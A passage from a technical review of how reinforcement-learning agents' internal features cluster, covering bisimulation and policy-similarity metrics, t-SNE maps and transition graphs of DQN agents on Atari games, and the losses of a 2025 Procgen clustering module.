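Here $P(s,a)$ is the set of probabilities for the next state. $T_d$ is the smallest possible total of $p \times d(u,v)$ over all the moves needed to rearrange one such set into the other, where each move shifts a probability $p$ from state $u$ to state $v$. This total is called the Kantorovich distance. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists "earth mover's distance" among its other names. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, the calculation starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. After $n$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^n$.

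Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and two states each have only one action and no immediate reward. One leads to a winning room with probability 0.50 and the other with probability 0.51. Otherwise they lead to a losing room. The winning room gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the losing room gives none, so the distance between the rooms is 1. Turning one set of probabilities into the other means moving 0.01 of probability across that distance, which gives $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$. The distance between the two states is therefore $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, although under exact bisimulation they count as different.

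This metric is too strict for judging what a particular agent does, because the maximum covers every action, including those the agent would never take. Two CoinRun frames in which the agent runs to the right over safe ground could be far apart because a step to the left is fatal in one of them.

The policy similarity metric avoids this. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the difference in rewards with a difference in behaviour:

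$$d(s,s') = D\big(\pi(s),\pi(s')\big) + \gamma\, T_d\big(P^{\pi}(s), P^{\pi}(s')\big)$$

In their definition, $\pi$ is the optimal policy, but the formula works for any policy. $P^\pi(s)$ gives the probabilities for the next state when the agent follows $\pi$. $D$ measures how much the action probabilities differ. We can scale it from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the policies choose different actions with certainty.

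Suppose two states share an action now and at the next step, need different actions two steps on, and agree from then on. If each action has only one possible outcome and $\gamma = 0.9$, we can work backwards:

- Three steps on, the two paths agree for good, so the distance is 0.
- Two steps on, the actions differ, so it is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$.
- One step on, the actions agree, so it is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.
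- Now, the actions agree again, so it is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

Under the last rule in the table, these two states are the same because they have the same best action now. Their distance under the policy similarity metric is 0.81, on a scale where permanent disagreement would be 10. Raising the discount factor to $\gamma = 0.999$ would increase the distance to 0.998, almost the same as if the two states needed different actions immediately.

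The metric can also put consecutive states further apart than states from different levels. An agent might run right for five more steps, jump, and then run right again. One step later, it has four steps to go before the jump. The action sequences from these two states differ at the fifth and sixth actions, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the states are $0.9^4 + 0.9^5 \approx 1.25$ apart. A state in a different level where the agent will also run right for five steps, jump, and run right again is at distance 0 from the first state. If features followed this metric closely, a frame's nearest neighbours would often come from other episodes, and its own successor would be further away. The metric therefore fits clusters that recur across episodes better than long runs of consecutive frames in one cluster.

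However, neither argument from the output layers leads to the policy similarity metric. The action output only has to determine the current action. Separating two states because their actions differ two steps later would require some further training pressure, which the value estimate provides only if the difference affects the reward.

### How close small networks come to bisimulation

Albers tested directly whether trained networks arrange states by bisimulation. The main experiments used DQN agents in worlds small enough to calculate the exact distance between every pair of states. In the smallest, a 3-by-3 grid, the agent can step forward or turn clockwise, and it receives a reward for reaching the centre. The grid has 36 combinations of position and direction, and Albers added an irrelevant input that randomly takes one of five values, which makes 180 states. By symmetry, the 20 states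 in which the agent is next to the centre and facing it (four positions, each with five values of the irrelevant input) are equivalent. An ideal network would give them all the same feature.

Albers computed the correlation, over all pairs of states, between the bisimulation distance and the distance between the activations in a given layer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the layer reproduced the bisimulation distances perfectly, up to scale. The correlation changed during training in three overlapping phases.

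1. The networks grouped states by reward over a short horizon. DQN takes its estimates of future value from an older copy of itself, which in this experiment it replaced every 50 episodes. After $n$ replacements, states fell into groups according to their rewards over the next $n+1$ steps.
2. The hidden layer came closer to bisimulation, and in the 3-by-3 grid it came closer than either the input or the output layer.
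3. The groups drifted toward equal action values, which is what the output layer has to compute. In the 3-by-3 grid this lowered the correlation with bisimulation. In an 8-by-8 grid with holes to fall into, it raised it.

The second phase is surprising because nothing in the output requires it. In these grids, two states are bisimilar exactly when their action values are equal, so a network could appear to be learning bisimulation when it was only learning action values. To separate the two, Albers built a version of the small grid with a copy of each non-terminal state. The copies had the same action values as the originals, but their worse actions led somewhere else. The features still moved toward bisimulation in the second phase, so equal action values can't be the whole explanation.

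No network reproduced the bisimulation distances exactly, and how close they came depended largely on their capacity. The plots tended to show a single group for each set of equivalent positions with 3 hidden units, but with 50 they typically showed a separate group for each position, and sometimes separate groups for states that differed only in the irrelevant input. These results illustrate the gap in the output-layer argument, which is that a network with spare capacity can keep equivalent states apart.

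The form of the input also affected how fully networks merged equivalent states. They merged these states more fully when the states' features started out close together, and the initial distances between features largely followed the distances between inputs, as expected with random weights. When Albers described positions by their coordinates, a single hidden layer couldn't merge the equivalent positions at all. Without merging them, the network needed more than 20 hidden units to learn the best policy, instead of fewer than 5.

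It is hard to predict from this what would happen in Procgen. The standard network's last feature has 256 numbers, far more than any layer in the thesis, but the network has to handle a practically unlimited supply of levels, so it may have less spare capacity than 50 units had for 180 states. Its many layers also remove the difficulty with coordinates. Repeating the measurement exactly is not feasible, since the calculation took several days for a grid with only 500 states.

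### What the policy keeps and what the value estimate keeps

Albers studied networks that predict values. In an agent trained with PPO, the same features are used by the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates the value. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the actor and critic separate networks to find out what information each would retain without shared features.

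They trained agents on all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels each. They then sampled 4,096 time steps and estimated the mutual information between the features and other quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are independent. The table compares the separate PPO networks with a shared one.

| Information in the features about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
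|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken, given two successive features | +23% | −48% |
| The feature at the next step | −96% | +324% |

The last row matters most for clustering by sequence. Features useful for predicting value are strongly linked from one step to the next, unlike features useful for choosing actions, which are hardly linked at all.

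Garcin and colleagues explain this with an imaginary assembly line, on which an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The most compressed features that still allow perfect decisions have two values, "accept" and "reject". Whether one part is defective doesn't help predict whether the next one is, so the sequence of features is as random as a series of coin tosses. The critic needs a different feature for every possible value, and the Bellman equation links these over time. In this example the critic's ideal features are useless for acting, because the agent can't tell from them whether the current part is defective. The best it can do with them is reject everything, because accepting a defective part ends the episode.

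A static clustering algorithm like that of Zhang and colleagues computes each label from the feature alone, so successive labels can't share more information than successive features do. If the table is right, clusters should form much shorter runs in a separate actor than in a shared network. The long runs in a shared network would then mostly reflect the value estimate, making them poor evidence about why the agent jumps. Clustering both kinds of network on the same games would be an easy way to check this.

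The same row weakens the objection that runs occur simply because successive frames look alike. The separate actor also received similar successive frames, but its features at one step were almost no guide to those at the next, so training can evidently remove this kind of continuity. However, the percentages are relative to the shared network, so the actor's 96 per cent drop leaves about 4 per cent of an amount that the table doesn't give. The estimates also rely on distances between neighbouring points in a high-dimensional space, and Garcin and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes underestimates the figures for the raw images.

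The division of labour is less clean than the last row suggests, because the separate actor also carried more information about value than the shared network did. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data the agent collected. The critic's estimates influence what the actor learns to do, and so which situations the agent gets into. With a separate critic, the frames themselves contained more information about value. The actor's features captured about 90 per cent of that information, practically the same share as in the shared network.

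Most agents still use one network for both the actor and the critic, so their features depend on a compromise between the two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-style treatment from August 2026 that draws partly on the work of Garcin and colleagues, describes the two ways this compromise can fail. If the critic's share of the training signal dominates, the features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. If the actor's share dominates, the value estimates may become inaccurate and destabilise training. The researcher chooses the relative weight of the two, so two agents that play equally well could have quite different clusters.

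Some researchers have added a training term that explicitly arranges the features according to a chosen distance. The results depend on the distance and on which part of the agent is trained this way. Albers trained DQN's hidden layer toward bisimulation and found signs of faster and more reliable learning. Garcin and colleagues applied MICo, a term that makes distances between features reflect differences in value, to the actor. It strengthened the link between successive features, but usually reduced the information they held about actions and generally lowered the agent's scores. Agarwal and colleagues trained features toward policy similarity instead, and their agents generalised better to new situations. If ordinary training had already arranged the features by policy similarity, the extra term should have made little difference.

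## What did time-aware clustering show in agents trained on Atari games?

Work on this question started with a t-SNE map that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published in 2015 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They tested DQN on 49 Atari games and made the map for one of them, Space Invaders. They let the trained agent play for two hours of game time, ran t-SNE on the activations of the last hidden layer, coloured each dot by the value the network predicted, and printed screenshots next to a few of the dots.

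As they expected, frames that looked alike tended to lie close together on the map. They also found that some frames that were "perceptually dissimilar" but close in expected reward were neighbours. In their example, from the end of a level, the frames differ in the orange bunkers that shelter the player's ship, which no longer matter much when few enemies are left.

Zhang and colleagues later summarised the Atari maps as showing that states with close pixel distances tend to cluster together. This leaves out the exception that Mnih and colleagues also reported, which is the more interesting finding. But the exception is not strong evidence, because it consists of a few chosen screenshots, with no count of how often such pairs occur. The explanation about the bunkers is also a guess, which Mnih and colleagues could have tested by erasing the bunkers from some frames and checking whether the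 features changed.

Predicted value doesn't fully explain where frames fall on the map either. The network predicted high values for screens full of enemies, and also for nearly empty ones, because clearing a screen brings a new, full one. Yet the screenshots of full screens come from the top right of the map and those of nearly empty screens from the bottom left.

### Reading the map by hand

Zahavy and colleagues, at the Technion in Israel, made maps of this kind for Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and tried to explain every region. They recorded 120,000 states per game, each with 512 activations from the last hidden layer. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, reduced the 512 numbers to 50, and t-SNE reduced those to two. They then wrote code to extract facts about each game, such as the ball's position or the oxygen left. They coloured the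 map by each fact in turn and worked out what the states in each visible clump had in common.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above the bricks and destroys many of them with no risk of being lost. In three of the clusters, the agent is digging a tunnel on the left. The ball is heading for the tunnel in the first, on the right of the screen in the second, and bouncing back after hitting bricks in the third. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until the tunnel was open, and the predicted value rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. The agent then moved to four other clusters, always through the same point on the map.

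One of those four clusters contains states where a bug in the emulator, the program that imitates the old console, let the ball slip through before the tunnel was fully open. Its predicted values were as high as those in the other clusters with an open tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent's representation reflects the dynamics of the game "and not only the pixels".

The high value is better evidence for this conclusion than the separate cluster is. The screen looks almost the same whether the ball is just above an unfinished tunnel or just below it, but very different rewards follow, and the network's predictions reflected that. The separate cluster could have a visual cause, perhaps that the leftover bricks were still visible. What happens next is much the same whether the ball got above the wall through an open tunnel or through the bug, so features that reflected only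 the dynamics should have grouped the two cases together.

In Seaquest, the map separated states mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver on board. The split by diver is expected from the argument about the output layer. Without a diver, the agent rose almost to the surface as oxygen ran low but didn't surface. With a diver, it kept shooting enemies until oxygen was critically low, then surfaced and refilled. It could join this refilling route at two places, depending on how much oxygen it had when it picked up the diver, but every path out of the low-oxygen cluster led through the same small area of the map to the refilling states.

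The "has a diver" cluster shows that the features distinguish between having a diver on board and not having one, and the surfacing behaviour suggests that the policy uses this distinction. Neither implies that the agent had learned what divers are for. Having a diver on board didn't raise the predicted value, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as it did at enemies. It never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six, and it scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts.

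The Pacman agent collected the bonus items in the four corners of the maze in a fixed order, starting with the bottom left and then the top right. Its clusters matched the stages of this route, and the states in each cluster shared a location and a pattern of remaining pellets. Appearance and meaning are hardest to separate in this game, because each stage of the route also has a particular appearance on screen.

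Some clusters seem to depend only on how the screen looks. When the submarine in Seaquest is destroyed, it turns black and white, then becomes a shower of drops, then disappears. Each stage had its own cluster, although the agent's actions presumably make no difference by then. The first states of an episode also fell into tight, separate zones. Some of DQN's four input frames are still blank in these states, and the network's value predictions for them were wrong.

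### From a map to a transition graph

Baram and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first one, admitted that reading a map by hand was tedious and took an experienced eye, and that no quantitative evidence supported the claim to have found skills. They automated the analysis with what they called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process, or SAMDP. "Aggregated" means that clusters replace single states, and "semi" comes from semi-Markov models, in which one action can last for many time steps. Zahavy and colleagues included the method in a longer version of their paper in 2017. It has five steps:

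1. Describe each state by three numbers, its two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate, all rescaled to the same variance.
2. Cluster the states with the windowed form of k-means, which averages each state with its neighbours in time.
3. Treat each run in a cluster as one long action, called a skill, which ends when the agent enters a different cluster. Record how many steps it lasted and how much discounted reward it brought.
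4. Estimate the probability that a skill starting in cluster $i$ leads to cluster $j$.
5. Ignore runs shorter than two steps and delete transitions with a probability below 0.1.

The result is a diagram of 15 to 25 clusters joined by arrows, with each cluster's average image drawn at the cluster's average position on the map. Rescaling gives the value estimate as much weight as either map coordinate, so states in the same cluster have similar values partly because of the method. This doesn't apply to the grouping by value on the earlier maps, which used only the activations.

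The researcher still has to choose the number of clusters and the width of the window. Zahavy and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows reaching 1 to 7 steps to each side, and compared the resulting graphs by four criteria:

- *Value error* compares the value of each cluster according to the graph with the average value that the network predicted for its states. It is the length of the vector of differences divided by the length of the vector of network values.
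- *Inertia* is the sum of squared distances from the states to their nearest cluster centres, the quantity that plain k-means minimises. A low figure means compact clusters.
- The *intensity factor* compares steps that leave a cluster with steps that stay in it. If 90 steps stay and 10 leave, the ratio of leaving to staying is about 0.11. The 2017 text minimises this ratio. Baram and colleagues defined the factor the other way up and wanted it large, so both versions favour long stays.
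- *Entropy* is the same measure as in the penalty rule of Baram and colleagues, and is low when most clusters have one usual successor.

To calculate the value error, one needs the value of each cluster according to the graph. Let $r_i$ be the average discounted reward from a skill that starts in cluster $i$, $k_i$ its length in steps, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that it leads to cluster $j$. The Bellman equation for whole skills is

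$$v_i = r_i + \gamma^{k_i} \sum_j P_{ij} v_j.$$

If $\Gamma$ is the matrix with the discounts $\gamma^{k_i}$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this becomes $v = r + \Gamma P v$. Moving the last term to the left gives $(I - \Gamma P)v = r$, so

$$v = (I - \Gamma P)^{-1} r.$$

All three Technion papers print this formula with a plus sign, as $(I + \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$, but the sign should be a minus. Suppose a graph has one state that always leads back to itself, with a reward of 1 per skill and a discount of 0.9 per skill. Its value is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, which is what the formula gives with a minus sign, $1/(1-0.9)$. With a plus sign it gives $1/1.9$, or about 0.53, because every second reward is subtracted. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since Zahavy and colleagues show values from the graph that closely match the network's own, and the printed formula would be unlikely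 to produce them.

The four criteria often conflict, since a wider window lengthens the stays but spreads the clusters out. To settle on one graph, the researchers ranked all the candidates on each criterion and chose the one whose worst rank was best. Under this rule, a graph ranked 5 on every criterion would beat one ranked 1, 1, 2 and 9.

### What the graphs recovered

The Breakout graph reproduced most of what the researchers had found by hand, including the tunnel. An early version by Ben Zrihem and colleagues, with 20 clusters and a window of two steps to each side, had a cluster for digging the left tunnel. That cluster had a clear average image and one main successor. Clusters with several successors tended to have blurred average images, which suggests that they mixed different situations. In Pacman, the clusters corresponded to parts of the maze and again had few successors. Zahavy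 and colleagues show no such graph for Seaquest, so the evidence for the refuelling route comes from the map they read by hand. The evidence for the emulator-bug cluster also comes from that manual reading.

The researchers stress that the graphs contain few arrows and take this as a sign that the clusters are well localised in time. But the low number is partly a result of the method. Removing transitions with a probability below 0.1 leaves each cluster with at most ten successors, whatever the agent does. The window removes brief visits, and two of the four selection criteria favour long stays and predictable successors. The agreement between the automatic clusters and those found by hand is more persuasive, because reading the map by hand involved no window. But the two methods were not independent, since both started from the same kind of t-SNE map, which changes from one run to the next.

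The team also tested whether the graph was related to the score. They used the graph to identify, for each cluster, the successor with the highest expected return, and treated the move to it as the recommended transition. For most clusters, episodes in which the agent made this transition more often also had higher total reward. Transitions in the best episodes also matched the recommendations better than those in the worst episodes. For the comparison of best and worst episodes, the 2017 version estimated the recommendations from one part of the data and tested them on another, which reduces the risk that the result is circular.

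### Ten thousand random clusterings

As a test of significance, the researchers built 10,000 more graphs by assigning the states to clusters at random. None of them scored better than the chosen graph on any of the four criteria. But almost any sensible way of dividing the recording would have passed most of this test, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

With 20 random clusters, the next state falls in the same cluster one time in 20, so the agent appears to jump between clusters at nearly every step. Each cluster is a random sample of the whole game, so all the clusters have about the same centre and inertia is near its maximum. Every cluster is also about equally likely to follow every other, so entropy is near its maximum too.

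Cutting the recording into 20 clusters of 6,000 consecutive states, without looking at the features, would reveal nothing about what the agent had learned. Yet the agent would change cluster only 19 times in 120,000 steps, and each cluster except the last would have exactly one successor. These clusters would easily beat the random ones on entropy and the intensity factor, and probably on inertia as well, since states recorded close together tend to have similar features.

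The result for value error may mean more. Random clusters all have roughly the average reward and the average predicted value, so a graph built from them could fit the network's values fairly well. It was therefore less certain in advance that none of the 10,000 would do better.

A fairer test would fit the clustering algorithm to data without the structure in question. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed a statistic of this type. It compares how much tighter the clusters become as their number grows with the tightening expected in reference data without clusters. For an agent, the reference data would also have to move smoothly through time, since a windowed algorithm finds long runs in any smooth path. This could be a random walk, or the features of an untrained network that receives the same frames. If the trained agent's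 graph still had clearly lower entropy than the reference graph, training would be a much better explanation than the clustering method.

### The eject button

In the most practical experiment, Zahavy and colleagues used the clusters to monitor an agent as it played. They built a graph from 100 episodes, then re-estimated its transition probabilities separately from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of those episodes. During 60 new episodes, they assigned each state to the nearest cluster and tracked which set of probabilities gave the agent's path up to that point a higher likelihood. When the low-scoring set did, they stopped the episode, which they called pressing the "eject button". The idea was that a human or another program could then take over.

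Suppose that from one cluster, the agent moves to cluster A 80 per cent of the time and to cluster B 20 per cent of the time in good episodes, but splits evenly between them in bad episodes. If it moves to A on its first visit, the path has probability 0.8 under the good set and 0.5 under the bad set, so play continues. If it moves to B on its next visit, the probabilities become $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and the episode ends because the path is now more likely under the bad set.

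Baram and colleagues give the average scores:

| Game | All episodes | Episodes not stopped | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 293 | 400 | 36% |
| Seaquest | 5,641 | 6,780 | 20% |
| Pacman | 230 | 241 | 4.7% |

The averages are higher only because they leave out the episodes that the procedure stopped. The agent didn't play any better, although the paper describes these figures as a performance improvement. If five episodes score 200 and five score 400, the average is 300, and removing the five low ones raises it to 400 without changing any episode's score. A real gain would require another player to take over the stopped games and do better than the agent would have done, and the experiment included no such player.

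Neither paper reports how many episodes the procedure stopped, but the average scores imply a minimum. Scores in these games can't be negative, so the procedure must have stopped at least 16 of the 60 Breakout episodes for the average to rise from 293 to 400. The minimum is 11 for Seaquest and 3 for Pacman. If the stopped Breakout episodes would have averaged 150 points, the procedure stopped about 26 of them.

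The experiment shows that the clusters carry information about how an episode will turn out, because stopping episodes at random would change the average only by chance. The Breakout difference looks too large for chance, though the papers give no error bars. The 11-point gain in Pacman could easily be luck.

The warning's usefulness depends on when it comes, which the averages don't show. Some clusters contain states in which the player is already dying, and a transition into one of those would count as evidence of a bad episode when it is too late to help. A simpler alarm might also have worked as well, such as stopping an episode when the network's predicted value falls below some threshold. That value is already one of the three coordinates used for clustering, so without a comparison to the simpler alarm, it is unclear whether the clusters and their order add anything to it.

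### How later work treated the Atari results

Zhang and colleagues later criticised Zahavy and colleagues' hand-read maps for their fixed scenes, the instability of t-SNE, the need to define features by hand for each game, and the lack of automatic clustering. The SAMDP had already resolved the last two problems, since it clustered automatically and needed no hand-made features, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports. It still depended on t-SNE and did not address the fixed scenes.

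Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, also write that the Atari clustering didn't explicitly consider transitions over time. That is a fair description of the first maps but not of the graphs, which used an entropy criterion very similar to theirs. They used their criterion to choose the number of clusters for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and found ten phases that followed one another in a nearly regular cycle. They clustered the policy's inputs, which are 17 measurements of posture and speed, rather than its internal activations, so the clusters describe the robot's gait more directly than they describe the network.

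Tests on altered games challenged the Atari findings more seriously. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) trained a modified DQN with cluster centres built into the network, 20 for each action, each tied to a particular expected return. The features formed well-separated clusters around these centres. They then added one extra pellet to Ms. Pac-Man, right next to a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangular formation of enemies by shooting from the far left. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent still shot from the far left and failed to clear it.

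Annasamy and Sycara call the features "extremely shallow" and think the agent had largely memorised where objects were during training. Their evidence is a few hand-made examples, and their network differs from the one the Technion team studied, so it doesn't refute that team's findings about the tunnel or the refuelling route. But it shows that an agent can have tidy clusters, organised by action and expected return, while doing little more than repeating a familiar path. In a game whose scenes never change, an agent that had memorised its route could produce a map very similar to that of an agent that had learned a general skill.

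## How does the 2025 Procgen study form its clusters during training?

In the Procgen study, Zhang and colleagues attached a small module to the agent's network to sort states into clusters while the agent was still learning to play. The Atari studies instead clustered recordings of agents that had finished training. Clustering during training makes the clusters much more convenient to use but harder to interpret, because the module can alter the features it describes.

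### How unstable is t-SNE?

Zhang and colleagues replace t-SNE partly because its maps are unstable. The quantity that t-SNE minimises isn't convex, so different random starts can produce different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton had already listed this as a weakness, but they also found that the quality of the result varied little from run to run, so a different map isn't necessarily worse.

t-SNE mainly tries to keep neighbouring points together, so two maps can look very different only because the same groups of points have moved. A fair comparison has to allow for this. *LambdaLens* (2026) does so by aligning the two layouts before measuring how far points have moved. *The Tree-SNE Tree Exists* (2025) uses the variation between random starts as a sanity check, on the grounds that structure that persists over several starts is probably real.

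Another simple remedy for the seed problem is to start the dots from a principal component analysis of the data instead of at random, because that start doesn't depend on the seed. The survey *Statistical embedding* (2021) describes experiments by Kobak and Linderman on t-SNE and UMAP, a popular alternative. Both methods preserved the global structure about equally badly with random starts and about equally well with starts computed from the data. Akhmetova, Eichhorn and colleagues also use a start computed from the data by default for their variant of t-SNE in *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE* (2026). Since a new seed changed the CoinRun map so much, the map probably began from a random start.

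An informed start doesn't provide a rule for placing new states. Van der Maaten (2009), in *Learning a Parametric Embedding by Preserving Local Structure*, provided one by training a neural network to compute each data point's position on the map. The trained network can place new points without moving the old ones. One could train such a network on features recorded from a finished agent, without changing the agent. Zhang and colleagues also use a network to compute the map, but they train it together with the agent.

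### From a feature to a cluster number

The module's small network $g$ reduces each state's feature $f(s)$ to a point on a plane, $y = g(f(s))$. The module then finds the nearest of the eight centres in a list called the codebook, and that centre's index is the state's cluster. The agent's network adds the cluster information back to the feature, and the policy chooses an action from the combination.

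The last step is unusual because the policy receives the cluster number as part of its input, so the clustering can affect the agent, unlike clustering done on a recording. The cluster number is computed from $f(s)$ alone, so it carries no information that the feature lacked.

The cluster number can still change how the policy responds. If $y$ lies almost halfway between two centres, a tiny change in the feature can flip the cluster number, which makes the input to the policy jump. If the policy has learned to rely on that number, the action probabilities jump as well. In a plain PPO agent, an equally tiny change in the feature would normally change the action probabilities only slightly.

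Early in training, the features are still poor and the clusters mean little, so using them could do harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore include a control factor that limits the clusters' influence at first and increases it as learning progresses.

### Training the map

The network $g$ has to learn where to put each state on the plane. As in t-SNE, the training compares two sets of similarities. In outline, the similarity of states $i$ and $j$ in the feature space is

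$$p_{ij} = \frac{\kappa\big(\lVert f(s_i) - f(s_j)\rVert\big)}{\sum_{a \neq b} \kappa\big(\lVert f(s_a) - f(s_b)\rVert\big)},$$

where $\kappa$ is a function that falls as the distance grows. On its maps, for example, t-SNE uses $\kappa(d) = 1/(1+d^2)$, which gives 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 3. The division makes all the similarities in a batch add up to 1. The similarities $q_{ij}$ on the plane come from the same kind of formula, with $y_i$ and $y_j$ in place of the features.

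The first added loss penalises a map whose similarities don't match those of the features:

$$L_{\text{map}} = -\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log q_{ij}$$

The second penalises the distance between the map positions and the centres assigned to them. For a batch of $M$ states, apart from constant factors, it is

$$L_{\text{code}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert y_m - e_{k_m} \rVert^2,$$

where $e_{k_m}$ is the centre nearest to $y_m$. Training adds both to the usual PPO loss, with weights of 500 and 1. The weights alone don't show which loss has more influence, because the two have different natural scales. Doubling every distance on the plane, for example, makes $L_{\text{code}}$ four times as large, while $L_{\text{map}}$ responds in a completely different way.

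The batch method compares only the states in the current batch, so it can keep learning for as long as the agent plays. Standard t-SNE compares every pair of recorded states, which for 25,000 states means about 312 million pairs. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered it infeasible for data sets with many more than 10,000 points, although faster versions now exist.

### Can a plane preserve the order of distances?

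Zhang and colleagues prove that a map with zero loss preserves the order of distances. If points A and B are closer together in the feature space than C and D, they are also closer on the plane. Zero loss means that the similarities $p_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ are equal for every pair. Both similarities fall as distance grows, so the pair with the higher similarity has the shorter distance in both spaces.

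The theorem is correct but rarely applies, because a plane has too little room. Van der Maaten and Hinton point out that ten dimensions can hold 11 distinct points that are all equally far from one another, which no plane can show faithfully. A plane can hold only three.

Zero loss can be impossible with only five states. Let A, B, C and D be frames from four unrelated scenes, each at a distance of 1 from the others, and let E have exactly the same feature as A. A and E are the most similar pair, so zero loss requires them to be closer together on the map than any other pair. The distances between A, B, C and D must therefore be greater than zero. They must also be equal, but four separate points in a plane can't all be the same distance apart. Real batches contain many similar arrangements, since they mix unrelated scenes with frames that differ only slightly.

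A loss close to zero doesn't guarantee much either. A batch of 1,000 states has 499,500 pairs, so the average similarity is about 0.000002. If the sum that t-SNE minimises is 0.01, a standard inequality still allows the differences between the two sets of similarities to add up to 0.14, which is enough to put a great many pairs in the wrong order.

In practice, maps lose much of the local detail in the data. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, compared seven methods by the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that remain among its ten nearest on the map, corrected for chance. The best method kept 46 per cent on a set of pathology images, 31 per cent on a million text passages and 12 per cent on an atlas of brain cells. None of these data sets comes from a game-playing agent, and an agent's features may lose less detail when mapped. Still,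 it seems more realistic to expect a map to keep the groups and lose much of the detail inside them than to expect it to keep the order of all distances.

The module assigns clusters from the states' positions on the plane, so two states that are far apart in the 256-dimensional space can share a cluster if they land next to each other on the plane. This can happen because a plane cannot preserve all the distances between states in the larger space.

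### A loss that can tighten the features

The loss for the map has the form that statisticians call cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting the same term splits it into two parts:

$$-\sum p_{ij}\log q_{ij} = \sum p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} \; - \sum p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of mismatch that t-SNE minimises. The second is the entropy of the feature similarities, which is high when all pairs are about equally similar and low when a few pairs account for most of the similarity.

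In ordinary t-SNE, minimising the KL divergence is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy because, as Van der Maaten and Hinton note, the two differ only by a constant when the data are fixed. In the Procgen agent, the data are features that are still changing. If the gradient of this loss reaches the layers that compute the features, training can reduce the loss by changing the features as well as by improving the map.

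Suppose a batch holds four states in two close pairs, and let $\kappa(d) = 1/(1+d^2)$. The table compares two possible arrangements of their features, counting each pair of states once.

| | Looser features | Tighter features |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within each close pair | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distance between states of different pairs | 2 | 3 |
| Similarity within each close pair | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Similarity between states of different pairs | 0.11 | 0.05 |
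| Entropy of the similarities | 1.69 | 1.33 |

Even if the map matched the similarities perfectly in both cases, the loss would be 0.36 lower for the tighter features. Gathering states into compact, well-separated groups therefore lowers the loss by itself, whether or not it helps the agent play.

The pressure also tends to reinforce the map's existing layout. With the map held fixed, the loss is lowest when all the similarity belongs to the pair of states closest together on the plane. So the gradient pulls together the features of states that are already close on the map, including states that are close only because the plane lacks room to separate them.

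This is an inference from the formulas rather than a measurement. The PPO loss also affects these features, and its influence may well be stronger. But if the effect is sizeable, clear clusters in such an agent would be weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces them on its own. Zhang and colleagues ran a relevant test with a stop-gradient, which blocks the gradient at a chosen point in the network.

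Replacing the cross-entropy with the KL divergence would remove the direct reward for low entropy, but the features could still change in ways that make them easier to draw on a plane. Training the map on a finished agent would avoid both effects.

The entropy is positive whenever more than one pair has some similarity, so the loss as printed can't be zero for a normal batch. The theorem about distances therefore makes sense only if "zero loss" means that the KL part is zero.

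### Why the centres follow k-means

The eight centres start in arbitrary places and have to move to where the states are. Take one centre $e_k$, and suppose that $n_k$ of the $M$ states in a batch are assigned to it. If $\bar{y}_k$ is the mean position of those states, the gradient of $L_{\text{code}}$ with respect to the centre is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{code}}}{\partial e_k} = -\frac{2}{M} \sum_{m:\,k_m = k} (y_m - e_k) = -\frac{2 n_k}{M}\,(\bar{y}_k - e_k).$$

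Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves the centre against this gradient:

$$e_k \leftarrow e_k + \rho_k\,(\bar{y}_k - e_k), \qquad \rho_k = \frac{2\eta\, n_k}{M}$$

Ordinary k-means moves each centre all the way to the mean of its points, which corresponds to $\rho_k = 1$. Here, each batch moves the centre only a fraction of that distance. This is mini-batch, or online, k-means, and it is why Zhang and colleagues can describe their module as clustering during training.

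For example, suppose a centre is at (0, 0) and 20 of 100 states are assigned to it, with a mean position of (1, 2). With $\eta = 0.5$, the fraction is $2 \times 0.5 \times 20/100 = 0.2$, so the centre moves to (0.2, 0.4). A centre with 40 states would move twice that fraction of the way to its mean.

A centre that isn't nearest to any state has $n_k = 0$ and doesn't move. It can stay unused for the rest of training unless the states drift toward it, so eight centres give at most eight clusters.

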